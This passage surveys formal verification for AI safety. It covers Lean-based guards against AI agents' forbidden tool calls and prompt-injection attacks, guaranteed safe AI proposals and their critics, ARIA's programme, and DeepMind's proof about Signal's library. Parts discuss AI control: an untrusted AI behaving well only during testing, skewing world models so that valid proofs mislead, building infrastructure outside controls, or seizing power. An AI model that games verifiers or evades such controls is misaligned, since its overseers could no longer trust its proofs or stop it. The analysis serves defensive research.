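"With feedback" means that LeanGuard tells the agent which rule it broke and gives a hint. The small drop in completed tasks on τ²-bench was not statistically significant. Without a guard, agents made at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and with LeanGuard they made none. The theorem guarantees this zero, because a violation here means a call that the policy denies. The judge's figures are a better test of whether the policy captured the original English rules, although the judge was one of the tested models and made mistakes.

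Agents completed far fewer ordinary tasks on DTap because Sankar and colleagues gave them permission to read data but not to change anything, so tasks that needed changes failed. For the phone company, whose ordinary tasks only required reading, the completion rate stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

LeanGuard can also search for a small change that would make a forbidden call acceptable. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend another 70, Lean can suggest 40 and prove that the policy allows it. In a replay of 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the call, Lean found a repair for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. People have to write a separate definition of which changes respect the user's intent, because a customer who needs something that costs 70 units may have no use for 40 units' worth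 of it.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves that seven invariants of a policy for coding agents hold over runs of any length. One is that an agent that starts without secret data never receives any. The proofs assume that a separate program correctly describes what each command does. No policy of this kind can check the meaning of an action it permits.

### Workflows and trajectories in Lean4Agent

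Cedar and LeanGuard check an action after the model proposes it, whereas Lean4Agent (Wang, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) checks an agent's plan before the agent starts.

The plan is a *workflow*, a graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges show which step can follow which. Each node lists the variables that the step reads and writes, an instruction in English, and a type that determines, for example, whether the model sees the earlier conversation. In Lean, a workflow consists of the nodes, the edges, an entry node, a set of exit nodes and the starting variables. A *trajectory* is the record of one run. For each step, it contains the node, the model's reasoning and tool calls, and the states before and after the step.

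Lean4Agent has three layers. The first checks the workflow's structure, much as a compiler would. It finds steps the agent can never reach and variables that a step reads before they have a value.

The second layer gives each step a precondition and a postcondition, like those in Dafny. A language model writes these conditions from the English instructions. For the office's purchasing agent, they might be:

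| Step | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Collect quotes | The request names an item | There is at least one quote |
| Choose a quote | There is at least one quote | The chosen quote is at most $500 |
| Place the order | The chosen quote is at most $500 | There is an order number |

Lean then checks that the earlier steps supply every precondition. If the designer had left the limit out of the second step, the check would fail at the third step and show which condition is missing.

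The proof relies on an assumption that Wang and colleagues call *LLMExec*. Write Π for everything known before a step s. The assumption is that

if Π satisfies the precondition of s, then running s *can* lead to some Π′ that satisfies its postcondition

The model may therefore do what the step requires, but nothing guarantees that it will. For the purchasing workflow, Lean would prove that the steps fit together and that a successful run is possible, provided the model can do each step. It wouldn't prove that the model chooses a quote of $500 or less. Cedar checks the price when the agent tries to buy.

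The third layer examines a trajectory after the run to check whether each postcondition held. Lean evaluates the conditions it can compute, Python programs check others, such as whether a web link works, and a language model judges those written only in English. The result identifies the step that probably caused a failure.

### Results on programming and research papers

Wang and colleagues tested the second layer on 50 programming problems from SWE-Bench-Verified that would each typically take a human engineer more than an hour, and on 100 multiple-choice questions about AI papers from ELAIP-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 40 candidate workflows. For each benchmark, the researchers chose three that passed the check and three that failed, and ran them with five other models.

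| Benchmark | Workflows that passed | Workflows that failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Verified | 58.3% solved | 43.5% solved | 14.8 points |
| ELAIP-Bench | 36.6% correct | 27.5% correct | 9.1 points |

All five models did better on both benchmarks with the workflows that passed the check. The largest gap was 27 points, for Gemma-4-31B on the programming problems. But each group had only three workflows, and the groups differed in other ways, such as the workflows that passed tending to have better procedures for retrying after an error. Passing the check seems to be a good indicator of a well-designed plan, which is useful even if the missing conditions didn't cause the failures.

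A person could easily have overlooked some of the faults. In one programming workflow, the step that verified a repair needed details from an earlier step, but its type didn't let the model see the earlier conversation. In a workflow for the paper questions, the specification required independent judgements, but the model could see its previous verdicts while judging each answer.

Wang and colleagues also read all 1,460 conditions attached to the 12 tested workflows and found 36 mistakes, or about 2.5%. Nearly all of the mistaken conditions were too permissive, and correcting them didn't change which workflows passed. This review suggests that individual steps were mostly translated correctly, but it doesn't test whether a workflow that meets all its conditions does what its user wants.

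A companion method, LeanEvolve, has a model rewrite a workflow after a failed run and then try the same problem again. This raised the share of the programming problems solved from 58.3% to 65.7%, though part of the gain may come from having another attempt with the test results available. More direct evidence comes from 20 ELAIP-Bench questions that agents had first got wrong. Rewriting with Lean4Agent's diagnosis corrected about 7 percentage points more of them than rewriting without it, which is between one and two extra questions.

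### Action rules as partial goals

Rules for actions specify only part of an agent's goal. "No purchase above $500" is an invariant, and "get confirmation before an exchange" is a temporal rule, but an agent that never acts would obey both. The rest of the goal is in the user's English request, which the model interprets.

For the actions they cover, such rules have the same advantage as the proof about the car in the crosswind. The spending limit holds whether the model is careful, confused or pursuing a hidden aim, as long as every purchase goes through the checker and the request describes the purchase correctly. Rules about earlier actions extend the guarantee to sequences of actions, but only those that somebody thought to describe.

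The request doesn't include the agent's reason for an action, so Cedar returns the same decision whether the agent orders toner because the office needs it, because it misread an email or because it followed an instruction on a supplier's web page. Rules on tool calls also don't cover harm that needs no tool call. In the customer-service and travel parts of DTap, attacks whose harm lay in the agent's written reply still succeeded in 30.2% of runs with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it. A policy can require the agent to order from an approved supplier, but it can't control what happens after the tool call, such as whether the goods arrive.

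The office could add a rule that the agent may buy only what the office needs. Cedar would enforce it exactly if the context included a field called `needed`, but a person or program would have to set that field's value. AgentCore already supports a similar arrangement. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a Dogwood policy can depend on a score from an outside service, such as an estimate of how likely a prompt is to be an attack. The score can be wrong even though the rule that uses it is precise.

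## The guaranteed safe AI proposals

The proofs about the car and the purchasing agent each cover a small part of the world that somebody could describe exactly. Some researchers want proofs about everything a powerful AI system might do to people. They would write a formal description of the relevant part of the world, decide how much risk of harm is acceptable, and let a system act only if there is a proof that it stays within that limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of plans its name. Seventeen people wrote the paper, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

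### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) is an early and unusually bold version of the plan. It starts from the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement if the logic is sound and the checker is correct. A superintelligent AI might persuade a person, or behave well only during testing, but neither would get an invalid proof past the checker.

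Finding a proof can be very hard because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one takes little computation. Metamath, a proof system for set theory, has a checker that is about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People can therefore have an AI they don't trust write both a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. They need to understand the specification and the checker, but not the program or the proof.

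Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to get much better at searching for proofs, partly by splitting them into steps. If each symbol has two options, there are about a trillion candidates for a 40-symbol proof, but only about 2 million in total for two separate 20-symbol proofs.

They expect the finished programs to be ordinary code, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and other software would then extract its method as code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which a network learned to add numbers. An automatic tool turned its method into Python, and Tegmark's group used Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

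Tegmark and Omohundro propose enforcing the rules in hardware, with chips that refuse to run a program without a valid proof and devices that check a formal rule before they act. Terrorists who wanted to use AI to make and spread a virus would have to get past separate checks in the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones. Chips might also need a constant supply of cryptographic tokens, which a regulator could cut off to shut an AI down. Tegmark argues in the talk that governments should ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as they ban drugs that lack them.

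Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AI, partly because of Gödel's completeness theorem (which is different from his incompleteness theorems). The theorem states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

For a computer with finitely many states, this is correct in principle, because a proof could go through the states one by one, although it might be far too long to write down. The argument is weaker for the physical world. A missing proof shows only that the *axioms* allow a violation, and the axioms may be too weak to rule one out. No axioms that biologists could write today would settle whether most new molecules are harmful, even though many of those molecules are harmless.

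### World model, safety specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues divide a guarantee into three parts. The *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its environment. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* shows how well the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right. In their formal definition:

- A policy π takes everything the system has observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
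- A world model m takes a state and an action and gives a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next.
- A specification φ takes a policy and a world model and gives a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that someone comes to harm.
- A verifier V calculates or estimates that number, often as a range.

The system passes if V(π, m) lies within permitted limits, for example between 0 and one in a million.

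The world model gives a set of distributions because people can't put a probability on some things, such as what a stranger will do with a product. Economists call this *Knightian* uncertainty. The guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set, so a larger set makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to prove.

The specification also differs from an ordinary reward function in that its value can't exceed 1. Dalrymple and colleagues want the system to be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it has nothing to gain by optimizing further.

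They grade possible approaches to each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A learned black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned source of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
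| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Random tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
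| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Tests that would cover every input if they ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, plus a measure of how much is still untested |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The columns are separate scales, so level 5 in one doesn't correspond to level 5 in another. A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. A proof that a sorting program sorts is an example of level 5 for world models. It holds whatever happens outside the computer, so it needs no world model.

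The proof about the car in the crosswind would have a specification at level 3 and a verifier at level 9. Dalrymple and colleagues would put a handwritten engineering model like the car's at level 4 or 5. That seems generous, because nobody derived the model's four equations from the laws of physics, and the equations allow the car to change its sideways speed instantly.

### An order for DNA

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. In one, an AI agent screens orders for DNA and other biological molecules and decides which orders a machine may fill. The agent must verify that each sequence's "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound". Dalrymple and colleagues don't give a number for this bound, so suppose it is one in a million.

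**The specification.** For every sequence s that the agent approves,

P(harm | make s) − P(harm | refuse s) ≤ 1/1,000,000

Subtracting the risk that would remain if the system refused excludes harm that would have happened anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann also suggests comparing the system's actions with doing nothing. An agent that refused every order would meet this limit, so Dalrymple and colleagues also require it to approve sequences that benefit people.

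**The world model.** In a very simple model, refusing an order carries no risk, and harm requires both that the product is dangerous and that it reaches people. The risk of making s is then at most

P(dangerous) × P(reaches people | dangerous)

Suppose the order resembles a well-studied group of harmless sequences, and the model gives a probability of at most 5 in a million that it is dangerous. The customer is a university laboratory, and the model gives a probability of at most 1 in 10 that a dangerous product would escape from it. Multiplying these bounds gives a risk of at most 0.5 in a million, so the agent can approve the order.

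Both numbers need data. The 1 in 10 could come from records of laboratory accidents, but the 5 in a million would have to come from experiments on similar sequences. If a laboratory tests n sequences and finds none dangerous, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of 5 in a million this way would require testing about 600,000 sequences.

Even then, the result would apply only if new orders resembled the tested ones. A malicious customer would choose a sequence for which the data were misleading. Dalrymple and colleagues use this point to argue that tests alone are not enough, but it applies equally to a world model based on tests.

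The customer could also release the product on purpose, and accident records don't show how likely that is. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people *nondeterministically*, which means listing everything a person might do and requiring the guarantee to hold in each case. If the list includes deliberate release, the 1 in 10 probability becomes 1, the risk rises to 5 in a million, and the agent must refuse the order. To approve it, the agent would need evidence from about 3 million tested sequences.

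**The verifier.** In this model, the verifier only has to prove that the product of two numbers is below the limit. Lean could check such a proof instantly, but it would not check the numbers themselves, 5 in a million and 1 in 10, which are part of the world model.

The limit also applies to each order separately. If the company makes 100,000 sequences a year, each right at the limit, the chance of causing harm in a year could be nearly 10%. A regulator would need to limit the total as well.

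### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the largest project to build such a system. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, directed it at first. ARIA published the original plan in early 2024, work began in the middle of that year, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page.

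The programme originally had two aims, according to Ammann. It would show that AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. That would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a verified system that checks what the AI proposes. In April 2025, ARIA still described the goal as a new era for AI safety. The work had three parts:

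- a language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs;
- AI systems trained to use the platform;
- applications to physical systems such as energy grids.

ARIA also funded six teams to study how specifications could reflect society's values.

ARIA dropped the second part in November 2025, shortly before applications for its main funding round closed. Dalrymple said in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. AI had improved faster than he expected, and he thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this part to the tools.

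ARIA then cancelled the next round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than an open-ended chat service. It now says rapid progress has disproved its hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Existing projects could continue to their planned end. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

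Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. Ammann's May 2026 plan says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, above all by using AI to verify critical software and hardware.

In the summer of 2026, ARIA invited proposals from teams that would build and verify security-critical components and from teams that would attack them. It has since awarded £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has also opened a continuing call. It reviews applications each quarter and expects to fund a few more projects.

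Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because most of the world model describes machines that people designed. It also has a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the change removes the hardest kind of world model from the main demonstrations of ARIA's programme, which is therefore no longer a direct test of the objections to guaranteed safe AI. The change doesn't show that the critics were right, since ARIA's stated reasons concern the speed of AI progress, not the difficulty of modelling.

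The tools are still ambitious, as Ammann wants a common language for systems that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks, and a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. The database would also store *certificates*, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. One kind, a *supermartingale*, can prove an upper limit on the probability of harm over any length of time.

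Suppose the water in a tank rises or falls by 1 centimetre each minute, with equal probability, until the tank either empties or overflows at 100 centimetres. Let V be the water level divided by 100. Three facts are easy to check:

- V is never negative.
- V is 1 if the tank overflows.
- On average, V doesn't go up from one minute to the next.

Together, the three facts imply that the probability of an overflow is at most V's starting value. If the water starts at 2 centimetres, the probability is at most 2%, however long the process lasts. For a complicated system, a neural network could search for a suitable V, and a small checker would only need to confirm the three facts.

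### Programs as diagrams in alifib

One working product of the programme is alifib, an experimental programming language and proof assistant. Its lead developer describes it in a notebook hosted by Ink & Switch, a research lab. Programs in alifib are diagrams, and so are the records of what happens when they run.

One example uses words made of the letters a and b, with a single rule:

```text
swap: a b -> b a
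```

The rule applies to the word a b a b in two places. After three swaps, the word is b b a a and no more swaps are possible. An ordinary language would keep only the final word. In alifib, the word is a one-dimensional diagram and the whole run is a two-dimensional diagram whose lines trace how each letter moved. In general, a computation on n-dimensional diagrams is an (n + 1)-dimensional diagram. A user can inspect the run, replay it, or use it as data in another computation. A larger example evaluates 57 × (12 + 30) and returns a record of every step, ending in 2394.

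The developer calls this *computational transparency*. A conventional proof can show that a program is correct, but users must still trust the compiler and machine that run the program. In alifib, a well-formed record of a run is proof that every step followed the rules. AI agents can build such records through their own interface to alifib, and the kernel checks each step as it would a person's.

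The records would help people audit what an AI did. They don't remove the trusted base, since alifib's own interpreter also has to run on a computer. The language is still far from modeling a hospital or a power grid. The published examples so far come from arithmetic, rewriting systems and abstract mathematics, and the part of the language that will handle input and output is still being designed.

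### Models of bodies and societies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes the most detailed case against these plans. Dickson considers a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and points out that biologists don't know what about 40% of human RNA does.

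Society may be even harder to model. A chatbot's developer might want to prove that an answer won't spread misinformation. But the user could post the answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer can't know whose minds to include in the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be rough as long as it includes its own uncertainty. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If a system is provably safe for n steps in the model, it is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

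(1 − ε)ⁿ

For an ε of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives about 90% after 1,000 steps but only 37% after 10,000. It therefore helps to verify a system for a short period and then check it again, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Using the formula still requires knowing ε, which is difficult for a situation that has never occurred.

They also argue that an AI could only carry out a complicated plan to seize power if it could predict the world accurately, so if such an AI is possible, an accurate enough world model must be too. This doesn't quite follow. The AI needs to predict the results of one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might follow. The AI's predictions might also come from a network that nobody can interpret, which would put them at level 1 on the scale for world models.

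A more convincing reply is to ask for less. In a comment on the post, one reader objected that Dickson had attacked a much stronger proposal than the real one, which was to check narrower questions about harmful DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues do mention synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Omohundro, answering Dickson, proposed that a synthesiser should make only sequences that carry a digital signature from an authority that has judged them safe. As a Lean statement, this might be:

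```lean
∀ s, makes machine s → signed authority s
```

The proof would cover the cryptography and the design of the machine, and would need no model of the human body. Experts would still have to decide which sequences are safe to sign, so the proof would not show that the products are harmless. The controls would still improve security, since anyone can now buy a synthesiser without them.

Omohundro also narrowed the larger goal in these exchanges to protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI, rather than proving that an AI modelled on the human brain would always behave safely. Another participant replied that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere.

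### Starting conditions that nobody can measure

Even a perfect model of the laws of nature would need data on the initial state of the world. Dickson gives the example of a 2024 map of human brain tissue that Google scientists helped produce. It covers a millionth of a brain and takes up 1.4 petabytes, and people have checked only a small part of it for errors. Dalrymple and colleagues concede the general point in a footnote, where they write that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They say people must infer such facts from data and allow for uncertainty but, as Dickson complains, they don't explain how.

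Omohundro answered that a proof doesn't always need an exact starting state. Consider a weight on a spring without friction. Its total energy never changes, so if k is the stiffness of the spring and E is the energy, the weight can never be further from its resting point than

√(2E / k)

If the spring has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and the energy is at most 1 joule, the weight can never be more than 10 centimetres from its rest position. This can be proved without knowing the weight's starting position or speed. The proof about the car in the crosswind is similar, because its invariants hold for every pattern of wind within the stated limits.

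Engineers can often design a machine to have a useful invariant. Nobody designed the immune system that way, and nobody knows an invariant for it that would separate harmless viruses from dangerous ones. Omohundro's answer therefore works well for locks, chips and power supplies, but much less well for the human body.

### A formal definition of harm

Dickson also doubts that people can define some kinds of harm at all. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. A rule against false images would miss it, and a rule against misleading images would have to define "misleading".

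Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm as a starting point. It uses a *causal model*, a set of equations that can predict what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Every outcome has a utility from 0 to 1, and each situation has a *default* utility that represents what people would normally expect. An action causes harm if

1. it leads to an outcome with a utility below the default, and
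2. a different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a hospital robot gives a patient the wrong drug, and the outcome has a utility of 0.4. The default is 0.7, and the right drug would have led to 0.8, so the robot has harmed the patient. If someone had set the default at 0.3, perhaps because patients with this disease usually do badly, the same mistake would not count as harm. The definition makes the disagreement precise, but people still have to choose the default and the utilities.

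Two further replies are more practical. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that many valuable specifications, such as one that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, don't mention harm. Dalrymple and colleagues add that almost every approach to AI safety has to formalise what the AI should do, so the problem isn't unique to theirs. Both points are fair, but a vague goal that training only approximates may still produce a fairly well-behaved system, whereas a proof of the wrong formula gives people unjustified confidence.

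### Whether the proof describes this machine

The other main objection applies even to a perfect specification, because every theorem is about a model, not the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the landing software, but they proved nothing about the parachute, the landing itself, or what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and by one estimate, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

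Someone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser must also check that their machine matches the one described in the proof, because it could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer running it. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

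Physical effects can compromise a system even when the proof about it is correct. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same part of a computer's memory so often that nearby bits change. A proof that assumes bits are stable doesn't apply to a computer vulnerable to this attack. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that hackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware.

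Proponents of guaranteed safe AI argue that every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so others can challenge them. They would also monitor the system as it runs. If observations contradicted the model, a simpler backup would take over and bring the system to a safe state. Omohundro proposes hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys, so that a modified machine can no longer prove its identity. These measures make failures less likely and easier to notice, but the sensors and the backup need proofs and models of their own.

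Omohundro compared the position with bridge building. Engineers use approximate models and well-tested rules, yet few bridges fall down, and Lean could check that a design follows the rules. Another participant replied that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand. An AI trying to make it collapse could look for a design that follows every rule and still fails. The reply seems the better argument when the designer is an untrusted AI, which is the case guaranteed safe AI is supposed to cover.

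An older form of the objection is weaker. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories. Omohundro replied that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience. Few of the failures in this debate depend on unknown physics. Rowhammer, for example, exploits ordinary electrical effects that the digital model leaves out.

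### What better AI provers would change

Better provers weaken the objection that verification takes too much work. In the past, the effort grew so quickly with the size of a system that engineers verified only small, critical parts. AI can now do much of that work, and Ammann's plan depends on this. Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

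A better prover can also handle a more detailed world model or a wider range of uncertainty. In the DNA example, it could handle thousands of factors instead of two. But it could not reduce the 600,000 experiments that support one of those factors, measure a patient's cells, or confirm that a machine matches its blueprint. An AI that designed and ran good experiments might help with those problems, but that is a different skill from proving theorems and requires laboratories and time.

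AI could help indirectly with defining harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could find cases where two proposed specifications disagree, such as the hospital patient under different defaults. People would still have to choose between the specifications, but they could see how they differ.

Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Making proofs easy to check therefore gives only limited protection against an untrusted AI. The checker will reject a false proof, but if the AI also helps to write the world model and puts the risk of a laboratory escape at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, every later proof can still be valid. Ammann accepts that the benefit of AI assistance depends partly on how reliable and well aligned the assistants are, and has asked for tools that help people find hidden assumptions.

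## The Signal encryption library and specifications written by AI

If AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will have to spend more of their time on specifications. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a large project in which its researchers and a team of AI agents proved in Lean that the compiled code of Signal's encryption library has certain security properties. Signal is a messaging app, and WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same encryption protocol. The project took four weeks, and most of the effort went into deciding exactly what to prove.

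### What the protocol is for

The Signal protocol has two main parts. The first, PQXDH, gives two people a shared secret, even if one of them is offline and has left some information on a server. The second, the Triple Ratchet, keeps changing the encryption keys during the conversation.

A very simple ratchet computes each key from the one before:

kₙ₊₁ = H(kₙ)

H is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A thief who copies k₅ from a phone can compute k₆ and every later key but can't work back to k₄, so the old messages stay secret. To protect new messages too, the two phones regularly mix in fresh secrets, and after the next exchange the thief can't use k₅ to compute the new keys.

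Cryptographers distinguish *forward secrecy*, which protects messages sent before an attacker copies a phone's secrets, from *post-compromise security*, which protects messages sent afterward. Neither protects against an attacker who keeps access to the phone and reads each new secret as it arrives. A specification therefore has to state what the attacker copied, when, and whether the attacker still has access.

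### From security goals to machine instructions

DeepMind calls its system AlphaProof Code. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers worked with several AI models to translate Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents running on DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon model wrote the proofs. Agents also audited the result and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to recheck.

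Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the team first settled the scope and wrote instructions for each type of agent, such as specification writers and proof workers. Agents then described the machine in Lean, including its memory, its system calls and the instructions of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design found in most phones. An instruction that adds two registers, for example, becomes a function from the processor's old state to its new one, in which the sum wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴. If the definition left out the wrapping, every proof that used it would be about a processor that behaves differently from real ones.

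Only then did the team and its agents specify Signal's library, libsignal. The proof has two halves, much like the proof about the car in the crosswind:

the compiled code behaves as the specification requires

anything that behaves as the specification requires has the security properties

The first half took 5.3 million lines of Lean because it follows the program instruction by instruction. The second half, which is the mathematics of the protocol, took about 1.2 million.

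Most earlier verification work on cryptographic protocols covered only the design. DeepMind's team proved its theorem about the compiled program, so the result doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. AWS, by contrast, relies on random tests to check that the Rust code its customers run matches its Lean model of Cedar.

The team also put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is better evidence of insecurity than a failed search for a proof of security, since a search can fail because the agents weren't good enough. The proofs also show that the specifications were strong enough to exclude two mistakes Signal's programmers had made.

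### What stayed outside the proof

The theorem depends on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. The theorem covers one build of the library, for Linux on AArch64. The proof represents the basic cryptographic operations only as *contracts*, statements of what each operation should do, and assumes that the operations fulfil them.

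Some of the assumptions are mathematical. PQXDH is meant to keep messages confidential even from an attacker with a quantum computer, but its method for confirming who is at the other end still assumes that the attacker can't solve a problem that a large quantum computer could solve.

The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the Signal app. Tom's Hardware points out that it probably wouldn't catch code added to the app to copy messages before encryption. Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, lists crashes and memory leaks among the faults DeepMind didn't check for, and objects to headlines that took the result to mean "zero bugs". These limits are normal for a verification project, but a user who hears that Signal has been proved secure could easily think the proof covers more than it does.

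### The price of a proof

Proofs about real software used to take years. The best-known examples are seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and CompCert, a C compiler. Tom's Hardware gives twenty years for seL4 and six for CompCert, but the twenty is better read as person-years, since several people worked on seL4 at once. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the CompCert project's own figures of 42,000 lines of Rocq and about three person-years of work, spread over five years.

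AlphaProof Code produced about 150 times as many lines in four weeks. Line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI agents write longer proofs than people do. The project also had a head start, because parts of Signal's protocol were already formally verified. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* notes that DeepMind hasn't disclosed what the computing cost.

Other projects do report costs. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, which verified curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses. Given only contracts for the library's public functions and a set of trusted definitions, CryptoProver wrote all the internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours, for $466.99. The proofs cover only the portable version of the code, not the versions tuned for particular processors. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic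 Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents wrote about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof, at an average cost of a few dollars per verified line of Rust. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of those proofs, and several newer models have since overtaken it.

One expert also directed a group of AI agents that moved CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The Rocq source was 149,038 lines long, and the agents had to rebuild the proofs of 4,908 statements. The expert intervened 1,071 times. Nearly 90% of these interventions were about organising the work, and only three gave technical direction.

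The CryptoProver agents started from contracts that somebody had already written, and the agents porting CompCert had a complete original to copy. DeepMind's team had to write much more of its own specification. The researchers spent most of their effort on specifications, and wrote that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". They also found that writing specifications against real code was a severe test of the published literature.

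Reading is also slow. The 26,000 trusted lines are only 0.4% of the total, but one careful reader would need 260 hours to read them at 100 lines an hour. If the 1% that the agents flagged for review is measured in lines of Lean, it adds another 65,000 lines.

### Half of the reference answers were wrong

AI can also write specifications, so the division of labour may not last. *Vericoding* means generating code together with a proof that the code meets a specification. The most demanding vericoding benchmarks give the AI only an English description, from which it must produce the specification, the program and the proof.

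CLEVER is a 2025 benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean. For each problem, the AI writes a formal specification and proves that it is equivalent to a hidden reference specification that a person wrote. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. When CLEVER came out, the best systems completed both steps for one problem. They completed the specification step for 3 problems and the program step for 14.

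Scores rose quickly. The specialised system Goedel-Code-Prover later reached 54.0% on the correctness proofs alone. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) then ran three general-purpose coding agents on the full benchmark, and the best one solved 59 of the 161 problems. The agents didn't work under the original ten-minute limit, so this result isn't strictly comparable with the earlier score of 1, but the increase is too large for that difference to matter much.

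Most of the remaining failures were not failures of proof. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. They sent each finding to the CLEVER team, which accepted all of them. An earlier check that ran the specifications on test inputs had flagged only 18 problems.

The table shows the results when the agents wrote specifications with some guidance and examples. "Valid" means the specification was an acceptable reading of the English.

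| Model | Valid, of 161 | Proved equivalent to the reference, of 161 | Proved equivalent, of the 80 with a sound reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 157 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 140 | 56 | 55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 123 | 42 | 41 |

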